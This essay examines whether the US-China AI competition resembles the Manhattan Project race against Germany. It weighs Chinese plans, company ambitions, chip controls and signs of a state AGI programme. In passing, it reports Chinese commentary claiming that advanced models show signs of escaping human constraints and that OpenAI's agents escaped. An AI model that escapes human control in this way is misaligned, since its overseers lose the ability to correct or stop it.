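The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany still had a first-rate chemical industry and Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. Einstein pointed out in his letter to Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. In 1940 the German army captured a large stock of uranium ore in Belgium. It also captured the Norwegian plant that made nearly all of the world's heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Many Allied scientists had studied in Germany and knew how good their former colleagues were, but they did not know what Germany was doing with its scientists and materials.

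The German army began nuclear research in September 1939. It reviewed the work in the winter of 1941–42, when the invasion of the Soviet Union had stalled, and decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. It then passed the research to a civilian council. In June 1942 Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer later wrote that the scientists had asked for surprisingly little money, and that he gave up on a bomb by the autumn because they had told him not to expect one for three or four years. Small teams kept working on a reactor but never achieved a chain reaction.

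Germany therefore dropped out just as the United States was committing itself. Groves took command that September, and Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants in December. Neither government knew what the other had decided.

Late in 1943 the Americans set up an intelligence mission called Alsos to follow the Allied armies through Europe and look for German nuclear scientists, papers and equipment. Its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist who knew Heisenberg well. In Strasbourg in November 1944, Goudsmit found the papers of one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues and concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Its scientists had got about as far as the Americans had in 1940. The following April the mission found Germany's last experimental reactor in a cave in the south of the country, and recovered about 1,100 tons of uranium ore.

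The news from Strasbourg did not slow the work at Los Alamos. Joseph Rotblat, the Polish physicist who left, had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying he had doubted from the beginning whether he was right to be there, but stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut. He resigned once he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project long before. According to *Rotblat* (2009), a blog post about his 1985 essay, American security officers then showed James Chadwick, the head of the British team, a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy.

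Rotblat explained in that essay why others had stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also recalled Groves, the general in charge of the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. If he remembered correctly, Groves already saw the Soviet Union as a rival before Germany was defeated.

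In the AI debate, an advocate of racing can say that nobody in 1942 could rule out a German bomb, and that wrongly assuming there would be none might have been catastrophic. That is a good defence of Roosevelt's decision to start the project. A critic can answer that the project carried on almost undisturbed after its original reason disappeared, which is a good argument about the decision to continue. The United States built the bomb first, but nobody was racing against it for most of the project, so the war can't support the popular claim that a crash programme beats a close competitor.

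### The commission's missing evidence

When the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI programme in November 2024, Commissioner Jacob Helberg said that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's report for evidence of this and found, as Dean Ball had, that AGI came up only in the recommendation to build it. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

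Lovely then looked at the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which set the often-quoted goal of leading the world by 2030. The plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $190 billion in today's money by Lovely's conversion. A commercial forecast made before the latest stages of the AI boom expected China's AI market to reach $155 billion by 2030, and America's $224 billion. The Chinese target looks like ordinary industrial policy, since a government that expected machines to do all cognitive work would presumably have aimed higher.

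Lovely also found technical mistakes, including references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a description of OpenAI as a model. He compared the commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens.

The mistakes are embarrassing, but a commissioner could confuse the names of AI products and still be right about China. A plan from 2017 is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders thought after ChatGPT appeared. Lovely's point that the commission had published no evidence for its most important assumption is hard to dispute, though he did not claim to have proved that China wasn't racing.

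### Official plans

Much more evidence has appeared since 2024. In March 2026 China's leaders published their 15th Five-Year Plan, which tells officials to "explore pathways toward the development of" AGI. Qian explains in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, and that this was a safe way to read it in 2017. The new plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose models, so China's leaders probably mean something like what Americans mean by AGI.

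But "explore" suggests less urgency than a race would, and the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. China's leaders are far more definite about using AI. According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), they want it in 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of a dozen specialists interviewed for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), describes China's biggest AI policy of recent years as AI "plus" other things, such as manufacturing and scientific research.

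Other analysts read the same policy differently. China Brief (2025) argues that AGI is now part of China's overall modernization strategy, and that Beijing sees advanced models and widespread use of AI as reinforcing each other. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, goes further and treats it as confirmed that the national government is taking part in a race to AGI.

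Some of this disagreement is about what AGI would be, so China and the United States could both say they want AGI while working on rather different machines. Many leading Chinese scientists think that human-level intelligence needs a body, or at least a lot of experience of the physical world. Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 at a session chaired by President Xi Jinping, describes AGI as machines that can perceive, act in and adapt to their surroundings. People who believe this would build robots and gather data from them for years. The leading American companies expect a faster route, in which AI writes the code for better AI.

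### Companies and money

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of an investors' meeting in May 2026 shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building AGI. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, says it is too. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Opinion outside China has moved too. In 2025 the magazine The Wire China published *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, but after Kimi K3 and a strong Zhipu model came out, another article in the magazine said it was a misconception that Chinese laboratories weren't focused on the frontier.

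Some Chinese organisations use AI to develop AI without calling it self-improvement. MiniMax, which other Chinese firms regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian points out that an American laboratory would probably have described either as AI improving itself. She advises analysts to watch what Chinese systems can do and pay less attention to slogans. This is sensible, but it makes intentions even harder to judge, since a company that only wants cheaper software would also automate its programming.

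None of this amounts to a Chinese Manhattan Project. China's AI companies compete with one another, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of serious contenders in China and three in the United States. The Chinese companies also have much less money than their American rivals, and VandeHei says China's models cost a fraction of the American investment.

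When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, Beijing limited imports of it to protect Chinese chip makers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government racing to build AGI would have bought every H200 it could get. Beijing accepted less computing power now in exchange for a stronger chip industry later, which makes sense only if it expects the competition to last many years. Chinese leaders might still want to win that competition, but they aren't acting as though the next two or three years will decide it.

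### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs.

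The essay counts against the claim that Chinese leaders have never heard of these dangers. As recently as September, VandeHei had written that the regime worried mainly about AI turning people against the Party. But Qing didn't ask anyone to slow down. He attacked "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, for export controls and exclusive clubs, and suggested that governments begin with easy subjects such as disaster relief and climate warnings. Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), published on the journal's website in July, had blamed America's market-led approach for the escape of OpenAI's agents and insisted that the answer was not to stop developing AI.

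Chinese officials have also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and see calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Nor is an essay in a Party journal a change of policy. Still, Presidents Trump and Xi met three days after the essay appeared, and Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short account of the meeting gave little detail. That phrase alone shows little, but Trump and Xi had a chance to discuss guardrails, which Roosevelt never had with Hitler.

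### How far behind China is

Estimates put China's best models between three months and half a year behind America's. VandeHei writes that most experts Axios talks to put the gap at about half a year, but that nobody can measure it fully reliably and every new model changes the estimates. The Modern War Institute gives the three-month figure for open models, which include most of China's best.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. A percentage can understate the gap when the best models are already close to full marks, because the test can no longer show a large difference. A gap measured in months is easier to interpret. All these figures compare published models, so they would miss any stronger model that a laboratory had not released.

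Copying explains part of China's progress. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported Chinese attempts to train on their models' outputs. Brookings thinks copying is only a partial explanation, because Chinese laboratories also publish inventions of their own. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who thinks Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe, told Thompson that they see themselves as "fast followers". A fast follower can stay three months behind for years without being able to overtake the leader. But it could also build much the same system three months after the leader does, which would undermine any plan that depends on a decisive lead.

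China is thus a far closer competitor than Germany was. Goudsmit estimated that at the end of 1944 the Germans were more than four years behind. The advocates are right that China is close, but there is doubt about whether it is pursuing the same goal.

### China's own "Manhattan Project"

Americans also use the comparison to describe what China is doing. The best-known case is Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025). It reported that engineers in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and it has never sold one to China.

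Unnamed sources who knew the work called the Shenzhen project China's Manhattan Project, and in several ways it is more like Los Alamos than the Genesis Mission is. The state runs the programme, and Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers across companies and institutes. Former ASML employees work under false names with false identity cards. Some Huawei staff sleep at work during the week, and teams don't know what other teams are doing. The goal is also definite, since a machine either prints working chips or doesn't.

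Unlike the Manhattan Project, the Shenzhen project is an effort to catch up. The wartime physicists didn't know whether a bomb could be built in time, whereas the Shenzhen engineers know that the machine works because ASML makes it. They took apart older ASML machines and bought second-hand parts, but when Reuters reported on their prototype, it had produced light and no working chips. The government wanted chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML itself took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips.

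Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) added "AI" to the label in its headline, which makes the project sound like a drive for AGI. Better chips would help China train larger models, but they would also go into phones and weapons. One of Reuters' sources described the aim as getting the United States out of China's supply chains, which China would want even if nobody believed in AGI.

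### Three different races

*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reported that Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", but he didn't say what there was to win. The United States and China are competing over at least three things, and their relative positions vary from one to another.

| Race | What success would mean | Position in late 2026 | What would help the United States |
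|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Making the best chips without depending on a rival | The United States and its allies are well ahead | Factories, and controls on chip-making machines |
| Wide use | AI at work in most factories, offices and public services | Mixed. China leads in robots and in cheap models that anyone can adapt | Cheap open models, training and electricity |
| Superintelligence | A system far better than the best human experts | American companies lead by months | Possibly a crash programme, if it could be made safe |

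China competes hardest in the first two. More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to Chinese factories. Chinese firms also made five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, when VandeHei checked in September. Americans have good reason to worry about this, but a secret laboratory for superintelligence would not help put robots in American factories.

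The races affect one another. Superintelligence would probably need a great many chips, and a country with superintelligence might soon design better ones. An advocate could therefore argue that the race to superintelligence decides the other two. That may be true of the technology, but China's success with robots isn't evidence that China believes it.

In *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap*, Su and Jia (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue that people who see AI as another nuclear contest overlook how differently the technology works, and that those who see another Cold War reduce the world to two players. The second mistake matters here because the machines used to make advanced chips come from the Netherlands and most of the best chips are made in Taiwan.

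### What would show a race to AGI

Chinese speeches will not settle the question. Five other signs would tell us more, and some of them are already partly visible:

1. **The government gathers chips from competing companies for a few enormous training runs.** Nobody has publicly reported this.
2. **It buys all the foreign chips it can.** So far it has limited some imports.
3. **Laboratories stop publishing and stop releasing their models.** Their leaders said in July that they had felt no government pressure to do so, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, though Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting advanced models.
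4. **Official plans give AGI a date and a budget.** The Five-Year Plan does neither.
5. **Companies spend a growing share of their compute on getting AI to improve AI.** Several seem to be moving this way.

On this evidence, some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but the Chinese state is not yet racing for it. That conclusion could be wrong, because the Shenzhen prototype was complete for most of a year before the public heard of it, and CSET warns that the United States has no reliable way to track Chinese progress in AI. A state AGI project would be harder to hide than a prototype on one factory floor, because it would need several very large data centres. But the second and third signs would be ambiguous even if they appeared, since companies also close their models to make money.

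### How a crash programme could create its rival

The Manhattan Project helped start a real nuclear race with the Soviet Union, a country it was not aimed at. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies were reporting the same thing, and that autumn Moscow restarted its nuclear research. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb a top priority.

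China's chip project has a similar history. Washington began pressing the Dutch to block sales of ASML's best machines in 2018, and the drive that produced the Shenzhen prototype began about a year later. China had wanted its own chip industry long before that, but the controls made the goal much more urgent. They also slowed China down for years, as Reuters' sources admitted, so a policy that provokes a rival can still be worth having.

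An American AGI programme could provoke China in the same way. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, each country should race only if it expects the other to, and an act of Congress funding a race would be about as clear a signal of that intent as a government can send. Chinese officials who prefer to spend money on factories and hospitals would find it harder to argue with Liang Wenfeng. American officials are already strengthening his case. Sheehan told Thompson that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has said that losing to a Chinese superintelligence would mean permanent subservience. Sheehan doubts this, and says that specialists in nuclear security do too. But if Chinese leaders come to believe Bessent, they will conclude that China must not lose either.

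Advocates of an American state programme can fairly reply that American companies have been spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on an openly declared race to AGI, and Beijing has not answered with a state programme of its own. It may never do so, or it may only be waiting for enough chips. If the private race hasn't provoked China, a public one might not change much. But nobody can test this without risking a Chinese response, and an American programme would be difficult to cancel once China had responded.

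Washington has the means to check whether a rival is racing for the same goal and, because American companies are ahead, the time to do so before it starts a programme to beat one. Advocates can also say that waiting for proof is dangerous, as it would have been in 1942, but Roosevelt had almost no means of checking. Goudsmit got to Strasbourg nearly two years after the president had approved the plants. American analysts today can download China's models, read its researchers' papers and count many of its data centres from space.
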